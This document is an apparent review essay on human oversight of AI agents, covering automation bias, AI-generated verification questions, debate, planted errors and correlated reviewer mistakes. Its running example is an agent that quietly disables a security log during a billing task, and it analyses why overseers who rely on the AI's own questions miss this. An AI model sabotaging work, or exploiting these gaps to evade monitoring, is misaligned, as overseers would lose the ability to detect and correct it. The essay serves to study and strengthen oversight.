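| Quotes, claims, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Lower (about 45%) |
| All of that, plus confidence | No detectable change | 84% | Lower |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

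The 45% is calculated from the other published figures. A caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without the AI, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the results in the last two columns.

Only the selected quotes detectably raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be due to chance). The fullest displays helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people who saw them did much worse than people without help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

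A verdict caused significant over-reliance when it came with a confidence score or with reasoning, but not when it appeared alone. A list of claims with reasoning but no verdicts did not cause significant over-reliance either. This is mildly encouraging for AI-made breakdowns, since people saw how the AI had split up the sentence and did not clearly defer to it. However, where the AI was wrong, they still did slightly worse than people without help, and no group saw the list of claims without the reasoning. The reasoning also reveals much of the verdict. For example, most people who read "Multiple sources confirm that strawberries are a source of Vitamin C" can tell that the AI judged the claim accurate.

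An example that Jain and colleagues use to illustrate the AI's output also suggests why quotes might be more useful than reasoning. One of the claims was that strawberries provide a significant part of a person's daily vitamin C needs. In its reasoning, the AI compared an adult's daily need of 40 mg with the 58.8 mg in 100 grams of strawberries. But one of the quotes it had selected gave a range of 5 to 50 mg for fresh strawberries. At the low end, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The AI left this range out of its reasoning, so only someone who read the quotes could notice the conflict.

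### What changed with pay and practice

The study tested nine kinds of help, so one result as strong as the one for quotes (p = 0.023) could fairly easily turn up by chance. The case for showing quotes became weaker when Jain and colleagues repeated some of the conditions with other people, who could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. People with the quotes were right 72.4% of the time and people without help 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

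The bonus seems to have made people working without the AI's help more careful. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% in cases where the AI was wrong. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. People may work harder on a difficult sentence when offered a bonus, but still not doubt an answer that already looks well supported.

The researchers drew a third wave from the same pool of people, who by then had more practice at checking facts. On the 280 sentences, people without help were now right 74.1% of the time. Neither the quotes nor verdicts without confidence made a detectable difference, but people who saw the full output with verdicts and confidence did worse, at 70.0%.

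The quotes had probably saved beginners from having to find good sources, which practised raters could do for themselves. The pool may also have improved because weaker raters dropped out. Either way, overseers do their job for months, so they are more like the raters in the third wave than those in the earlier one. A company that chose a display by testing it on new staff could end up with one that makes its experienced staff perform worse.

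The quotes had also seemed to help when people's judgments were combined with the AI's. The researchers used the AI's verdict for the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people for the rest. This combination was 91.3% accurate when the people saw quotes and 89.3% accurate when they had no help. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain. In the third wave, the combination was 90.5% accurate with the quotes and 90.3% accurate without them.

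### Why selected quotes are still a frame

Even when the AI gives no verdict, it still chooses which claims to check and which quotes to show. It searches for evidence only on the claims it has identified, so it finds no quotes for a claim it overlooks. Requiring quotes to match the source word for word prevents invented evidence, but it can't ensure that the quotes are representative. If the AI had not selected the quote about 5 to 50 mg, nothing on the page would have cast doubt on the figure of 58.8.

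People in this experiment had some protection against such gaps because they could read the sentence they were judging and see that the AI had skipped a claim. An overseer can't read through 2,000 actions to see what the AI left out.

Suppose the second AI in the billing case gives no answers, only its eight questions and the relevant lines of the record. The overseer then has to judge whether the old invoices load, and may well catch a mistake the AI would have made. But the AI selected only lines that bear on the eight questions, so action 1,312 is not among them. Adding a ninth question about security settings would help only if the AI also selected the right line. If it quoted three harmless changes to settings and left out the log, the overseer would reach the wrong answer from real evidence, even though the AI gave no verdict.

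Showing more of the raw material reduces the AI's influence but takes more time. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the search results spent the most time on each sentence and were not detectably more accurate. The overseer could also read a random sample of actions, but a sample of 50 out of 2,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of including action 1,312.

### When the AI suggests how to check its own answer

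An AI could also give its answer and then suggest how to test it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confirmation bias* with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people verify its answer. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might suggest better checks.

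In one example, GPT-4 chose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. It preferred the one with a word it translated as "cry" over the one with a word it translated as "scream". The two questions it marked as most important were about the exact translations of those words. Both are sensible checks, but they test the distinction GPT-4 had already based its answer on.

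The suggested questions did not help. People who saw them were right 73% of the time, and people who saw only the AI's answer were right 74% of the time. Ten other people did the task without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so it is weak evidence about how people do on average without AI, but it shows that people could find many of the answers on their own.

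Among the first 67 participants, those with the AI's questions did slightly worse than those without (72% versus 74%). The researchers then changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the gap disappeared among the next 39 people. The money may have made people more thorough, or the second group may have been too small to show the difference.

In both conditions, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, includes participants' own explanations. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another researched each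 of the AI's questions, expecting a mismatch to expose a wrong answer, and became more confident after finding none. The overseer in the billing case made the same mistake with eight correct answers.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Finding no contradiction should then raise a person's confidence to

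0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 81%

If the search could not have exposed the error, confidence should stay at 75%. In the billing case, none of the eight questions could have exposed the missing log, so the eight correct answers should not have changed the overseer's estimate of how likely that kind of sabotage was.

Experts found that for each of the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, at least one of its six suggested questions could have led a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, though, they thought this of only 39% of the suggestions, and of 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People therefore had a promising suggestion each time, but many spent their 20 minutes on others or did not get far enough with it. Such a list can fail to help overseers who cannot tell which suggestion to pursue.

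### Whether conversation helps people check

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. People who could question an AI answered difficult questions better than either the AI alone or people without it, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the AI had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat with a stronger AI, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's. On questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference.

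The transcripts don't prove this, because people probably ask more about harder questions and get more of those wrong however well they check. But if the explanation is correct, the success depended on people knowing things the AI didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions. If the AI's errors are spread evenly, this person will correct 20% of them. If a better AI errs only on questions the person can't answer, the person will correct none of its errors, however the conversation goes.

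### Considering the opposite

Recchia and colleagues based another remedy on a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, which found that people show less confirmation bias when they explicitly consider other possibilities. An overseer who has accepted the note about slow tests could ask whether the test timings would be the same if the agent had switched off the log to hide something. They would, so the timings are poor evidence for the innocent explanation.

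Which belief the overseer reverses matters a great deal. An overseer who went through the eight questions after reversing "the tests pass" to "the tests fail" would check the software's quality twice. Reversing "this record is safe" means assuming that the record contains sabotage and asking where it would be, which could lead the overseer to permissions, payments and logs. The overseer would still need to know what sabotage might look like.

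Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking 192 people four questions each, on subjects similar to those in the experiment with freelancers. The AI was GPT-3.5, another model from 2023, and it had answered one of the four wrong. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before questioning it freely, and the rest went straight to questioning it.

People who had read both arguments were less easily swayed. On average, the odds they gave to the AI's answer rose about threefold, compared with about fivefold for the others. They were also right more often when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. However, the arguments did not detectably increase how much people improved. People who read them also gave less accurate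 probabilities than the others, probably because they were slower to trust an AI that was usually right.

Across both groups, people corrected 72 of the AI's 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%, whereas tossing a coin would have corrected half. In 20 of these 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person may just have followed it. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. People would have fewer contradictions to catch if the AI's mistakes were consistent or if it were trying to deceive them.

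When a question has only two possible answers and the overseer sees an argument for each, one of the arguments always supports the right answer. Studies that showed people several suggested answers lacked this guarantee, because all the suggestions could be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that two candidate answers helped mainly where the AI was right, and Shi and colleagues found that showing up to three lowered the correction rate. Real work rarely offers the guarantee either, because someone first has to reduce the possibilities to two.

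### Debate with a human judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a person decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems that know more than their judges. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false or weak claims, so that the person doesn't have to find them alone.

Two recent experiments compared AI debate with a single AI arguing for an answer the researchers had assigned. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and had about half of the judges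 start with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI with an assigned side | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI with an assigned side | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single advocate did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people also gave up fewer of their right answers after a debate (12% to 20%, depending on how confident they had been) than after hearing one side (27% to 41%).

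The gains look less impressive compared with guessing, which would have been right half the time because Carro and colleagues' questions had two possible answers. The published percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. When the researchers asked about a related fact instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Groups did better when the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

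The single advocate was also a weak baseline, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half of the time, while a real assistant picks the answer it thinks is right and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method, with human judges and a leading model, did better than showing people the answer the AI had chosen. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts did no better than people without help. They didn't over-rely on the AI either, but they may have ignored it because they had twice as much to read as any other group. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

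According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. This favours using debate for oversight, where two AIs can read all 2,000 actions and the overseer can't. In the billing case, an AI that had to argue that the work was unsafe would have a reason to search the whole record. Its best argument would be action 1,312, so the overseer would only have to look at one line.

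This depends on the debaters having a broad question. If they debate whether the new feature works, neither has a reason to mention the log. Both debaters are also usually copies of one model, as they were in these two experiments, so if that model doesn't recognise the change to the log as suspicious, neither will mention it. The judges in these experiments also had the question and both answers from the start, so the results don't show whether debate would raise a question that nobody had asked.

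### An AI assigned to object

A simpler arrangement is to let the overseer decide and then have an AI argue against the decision. Rahman and colleagues did not design their study to test this, but in 223 sessions their single AI advocate happened to oppose the judge's first answer. Of the judges who were wrong at first, 74.7% switched to the right answer, but only 49.3% of those who were right at first kept their answer. Overall accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

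If an AI always objects, accuracy afterwards is

0.493·a + 0.747·(1 − a)

where a is the share of people who were right before the objection. With these figures, objections help only when fewer than about 60% of people start out right. If 90% did, accuracy would fall to 52%.

A company might accept this loss to catch more sabotage. Suppose overseers have approved 1,000 records, ten of which contain sabotage. An AI that objected to every approval would change their minds on about seven of the ten, but also on about 500 of the 990 harmless records. Someone would then have to investigate all of these records.

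These figures probably overstate what would happen at work. Some judges changed their minds for other reasons, since 10% of those who had been right gave up their answer even when the AI agreed with them. People might also discount objections from an AI that they know has to object every time. They would be right to do so, because only the evidence in such an objection, not the fact that the AI objected, can show that they made a mistake. An AI that objected only when it could point to a specific line in the record would lead people to change fewer correct decisions, but it would not raise anything it had failed to notice.

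### A second list from a different model

To find questions that one AI leaves out, a company could have a different model break the same job down into questions, then show the overseer both lists. Comparing them would take the overseer little time, and any question on only one list would stand out. There seems to be no published experiment on this.

How much a second model's list helps depends on whether the two models leave out the same things. Suppose each list omits the decisive question for 20% of sabotaged records. If the omissions are unrelated, both lists omit it for 4% of the records. If the correlation (φ) is 0.6, about what Shi and colleagues found between two models' wrong answers, both omit it for 13.6% (0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16).

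A second model could still be more useful than the overseer's own list. If the overseer's list omits the question for half of the records, adding it reduces the gaps to 10% when its omissions are unrelated to the first model's, but only to 18% when the correlation is 0.4. The overseer's independence is therefore valuable, but it has to make up for a much higher rate of omissions. These correlations come from answers to set questions, and nobody seems to have measured them for questions that people or models fail to ask.

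The second model should probably have a different task as well. Two models told to split a programming job into parts are likely to produce similar lists about programming. A company could instead ask one of them to list the ways the agent might have harmed the company, without showing it the other's list. Carro and colleagues found some support for keeping AI reviewers apart. When copies of one model discussed a debate as a panel, members in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed when the panel included different models.

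Overseers may also read too much into agreement between the lists. Amin and colleagues (2026) analyse a mathematical model of people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. Overseers could make the same error with two AIs. An overseer who gets two lists about tests, speed and old invoices may take the second as confirmation that the first was complete, when the lists match only because both models learned the same idea of what a software review contains.

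## Keeping some reviewers and tests apart from the AI

When two models produce matching lists of questions, an overseer can't tell whether the lists are complete or are missing the same questions. To find out, a company needs some judgements that AI has not shaped. It could have people judge a sample of records without AI help, plant errors to see who catches them, periodically take reviewers off AI tools, or bring in outside evaluators.

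### What an unassisted sample costs

Suppose a company wants to know whether AI help has lowered its overseers' correction rate. It randomly gives some records to overseers with AI help and others to overseers without it. A realistic target is the fall that Shi and colleagues found with delegation, from 36% to 22%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large with a two-sided 5% test, each group needs

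n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two correction rates. With 0.36 and 0.22, this is 7.84 × 0.402 / 0.0196, or about 161.

The company needs enough records in each group to include 161 AI errors, because records that the AI judged correctly provide no information about the correction rate. The number of records therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. The last column assumes one hour per record and a 2,000-hour working year.

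| How often the AI is wrong | Records per group | Working years per group |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (about the rate in Shi and colleagues' study) | 460 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 8,000 | 4 |

As the AI improves, finding out whether people still catch its errors takes more work. The work needed would be greater than the table shows, because the formula treats every judgement as independent. If only a few people work without AI, each person's strengths and weaknesses affect many judgements.

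The company can halve the number of records by giving both groups the same ones, but it also needs to know the right answer for each record, and real work has no answer key. If an overseer disagrees with the AI, the company knows that one of them is wrong, but nothing draws attention to sabotage that both miss, so someone would also have to investigate the records on which they agree. In the billing case, that could mean the full 33 hours of reading.

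For sabotage, the sample becomes impossibly large. If one record in 10,000 contains sabotage and the AI misses a tenth of it, the company would need about 16 million records per group. At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare.

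A company could compare people's questions with much less work than their verdicts, because every record yields a list of questions whether or not the AI is wrong. Suppose that 40% of the lists from people who have never used the AI include a question about logs or permissions, compared with 10% of the lists from its regular users. By the same formula, about 30 lists per group would be enough to detect this difference. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison, which would show whether the AI's users ask about fewer things, though not how much sabotage anyone catches.

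### Planting errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses some could take a break, move to other work or get more training. Planting errors gets around the rarity of real ones, because the company decides how many there are and knows the right answers. About 161 planted errors per group could replace the 8,000 ordinary records.

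To measure the correction rate, the company has to plant errors that the AI gets wrong. If the AI flags a planted error, the test shows only whether the overseer pays attention to flags. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by altering the AI's scores.

A similar method could test whether overseers notice missing questions. The company would take a record with a known fault, let the AI draw up its questions, and delete the question that leads to the fault, much as the fault-tree researchers removed branches from their diagram. An overseer who still finds the fault can notice problems that the AI's list doesn't cover. There seems to be no published trial of this with AI-made lists.

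Planted errors cover only the kinds someone thought to plant, which is their main weakness. Anyone who thinks of planting a switched-off log would probably also add a question about logs to the AI's list. High scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence about kinds of sabotage nobody at the company has imagined. It would help if the people who design the planted errors had not seen the AI's lists and did not ask the same AI for ideas.

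Planted errors are also a poor way to grade individuals. An overseer who reviews ten records a day, with an error planted in one of every 50, would see about 50 planted errors a year. If this overseer's true detection rate were 70%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of the job. Pooling results across overseers is more reliable and avoids some of this harm.

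### What airports have learned from false threats

Many airports already plant errors, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. The airports' software inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a threat, such as a bomb, into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors.

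Besides measuring performance, the false threats are supposed to keep screeners alert. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they more readily decide that nothing is there. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. One of the researchers suggested that guards could improve through repetition, as adults do when learning vocabulary. False threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback that they almost never get from real ones.

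An overseer who raises alarms more readily will also raise more false ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating monitoring as a signal detection task, which makes this trade-off clear. Suppose an overseer gives each record a suspicion score. Harmless records average 0 and sabotaged ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An overseer who raises an alarm at scores above 2 catches 50% of the sabotage and flags about 230 of every 10,000 harmless records. If planted errors lead this overseer to lower the threshold to 1.5, they catch 69% of the sabotage but flag about 670 of every 10,000 harmless records. The lower threshold makes the overseer more suspicious but no better at telling sabotage from harmless work.

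Real threats are too rare for an airport to count how many its screeners miss, so the airport evidence doesn't show how much planting threat images helps screeners catch real ones. The case that planting improves vigilance therefore rests mainly on experiments about rarity. Screeners may also learn to recognise the planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of these images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Planted sabotage could have similar giveaways, such as a timestamp out of order.

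Screeners, like the students in the flight simulator, also know what they are looking for. Being more alert to familiar dangers may not help an overseer who never thinks about logs.

### Moving reviewers off AI tools

Mitchell and colleagues also propose moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and having them practise regularly without AI. The evidence on deskilling gives some support to regular practice, but theirs is a position paper, and they did not test any of their proposals.

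Whether rotation restores independence depends on how long the AI's influence lasts. If an overseer stops thinking in terms of the AI's eight questions after a day without it, one unassisted day a week might be enough. If the habit lasts for months, overseers will bring it into their unassisted work. The company would then be comparing two groups that had both adopted the AI's frame, so it would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the AI had no effect.

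Some reviewers would therefore have to do this kind of work without using the AI at all. They would be slow, and with 2,000 actions per record they could cover only a small part of what the other reviewers cover. They would be most useful for writing lists of questions and judging a few records in depth.

Airports also limit how long people do one task. European Union rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. Companies that rotate overseers would also largely have to guess how long each rotation should last.

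### Separate programmers who made the same mistakes

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers assumed otherwise in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without contact. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

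Knight and Leveson tested this in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

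Copying is unlikely to explain the faults that versions shared, because these always appeared at both universities. One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. When the researchers asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. People can find the same things difficult even when working apart prevents them from influencing each other.

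The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several former students objected that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They said their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

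The reply argues convincingly that the failures were not independent. It can't rule out that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, since nobody had compared processes in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than people would calculate by assuming independent failures, not that it was useless.

Knight and Leveson gave their programmers a six-page description of what the program should do. Their critics' later experiment used 64 pages, which also specified many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson argued that this left less room for the versions to differ. An AI's list of questions could likewise leave less room for overseers' reviews to differ. Five people could review the billing record in separate rooms, but if they all used the same eight questions, all five could miss the log.

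### When AI agents repeated the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs had confused the smallest circle that contains three points with the circle that passes through all three.

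Using different coding tools did not prevent shared failures. Of the pairs of programs that came from different tools and each had some failures, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues still conclude that combining programs is useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three.

Voting removed the errors that only one program made but left almost all the shared ones, and the average doesn't show this. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the 387, and a vote easily corrects a single bad program. About 68% of the three-program groups had no failures, but the published figures imply that the other groups still failed on about 416 inputs each. Overseers have an advantage over programs that vote, because a company can act on a single alarm without waiting for a majority, but this doesn't help if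 nobody raises one.

### Reviewers who share a few models

A company can estimate how much a group of similar reviewers is worth. If N reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, averaging their judgements reduces random error about as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent reviewers would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

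Using models from different companies may add little independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

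More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that question difficulty explains little of this trend.

People who use these models could also become more alike. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between a human panel's errors and the AI's rose from about 0.41 without AI help to about 0.65 with it. If two panels' errors were correlated only because each panel shared errors with the model, the correlation between the panels would be the square of these figures, or about 0.17 without help and 0.42 with it. Ten panels would then be worth about four independent ones without AI help but only about two with it. This is a rough extrapolation, because Shi and colleagues did not measure the overlap between panels that used the same model.

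Spiro looked for such an influence in practice and did not find it. He tracked 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from people learning more about the true outcome. This is only weak reassurance, because the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were far less accurate than they were.

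A company could track which models its reviewers use and make sure that the second reviewer of an important record uses a different model or none. It should also measure how often reviewers miss the same planted errors, because reviewers who use different tools or work in different offices may still make the same mistakes.

### What the law requires and researchers propose

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and remain alert to automation bias. The Act, passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company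 needs to check which date applies to its system.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since teaching Skitka's students about it did not reduce their omission errors. The Act also leaves most of the design to companies. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, explains that the developer chooses suitable measures and the organisation using the system must assign competent, trained people with the authority to act. Neither has to have a sample of cases reviewed without the AI or plant errors to test reviewers.

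The report also raises the question of how to interpret an exception for AI systems that perform only a "preparatory task". A company might argue that an AI that only drafts an overseer's questions is doing preparatory work, but the choice of questions can determine what the overseer finds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related gap in the usual models of human oversight, which assume a system that gives a person one output to judge rather than an agent that takes 2,000 actions.

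Langer and colleagues suggest evaluating oversight by comparing different interfaces and by measuring an AI system's performance with and without human oversight. The second comparison would show whether overseers improve the system's performance. To learn whether AI help has made overseers less independent, a company would also have to compare overseers working with and without that help.

Gaube and colleagues developed the seminar's ideas into a framework with three layers of oversight. People in the first layer check individual outputs as they appear, those in the second look for patterns over time, and those in the third check compliance with rules and contracts. The researchers applied the framework on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. That is a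 useful finding about roles, but they did not test whether the framework helped anyone catch more errors. People in all three layers could also miss the same errors if they relied on summaries from the same AI.

Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should oversee an AI if they benefit when its output is approved. They also recommend that people record their own decision before seeing the AI's, which they say prevents anchoring. The experiments in which people judged first support this for the initial answer, but much less for the final one.

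### Evaluators from outside the company

Outsiders have less reason to approve a company's work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents arrange independent reviews and obtain access to incident records. An AI company could go further and let outside evaluators work inside it.

A right to publish without the company's approval would help protect these evaluators from pressure, but it wouldn't make their errors independent of the AI's. An evaluator who asks the company's model to summarise 2,000 actions may miss the same action that the company's staff miss. To achieve that independence, an agreement would also need to cover which AI systems the evaluators use and set aside some records for them to examine without AI.

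Embedded evaluators could also design the planted errors. They would know the company's systems well enough to make the errors realistic. If they wrote the errors before seeing the AI's lists, they would also be more likely to include kinds of sabotage that the lists leave out. No published study seems to have compared how many AI errors embedded evaluators catch with how many a company's own overseers catch.
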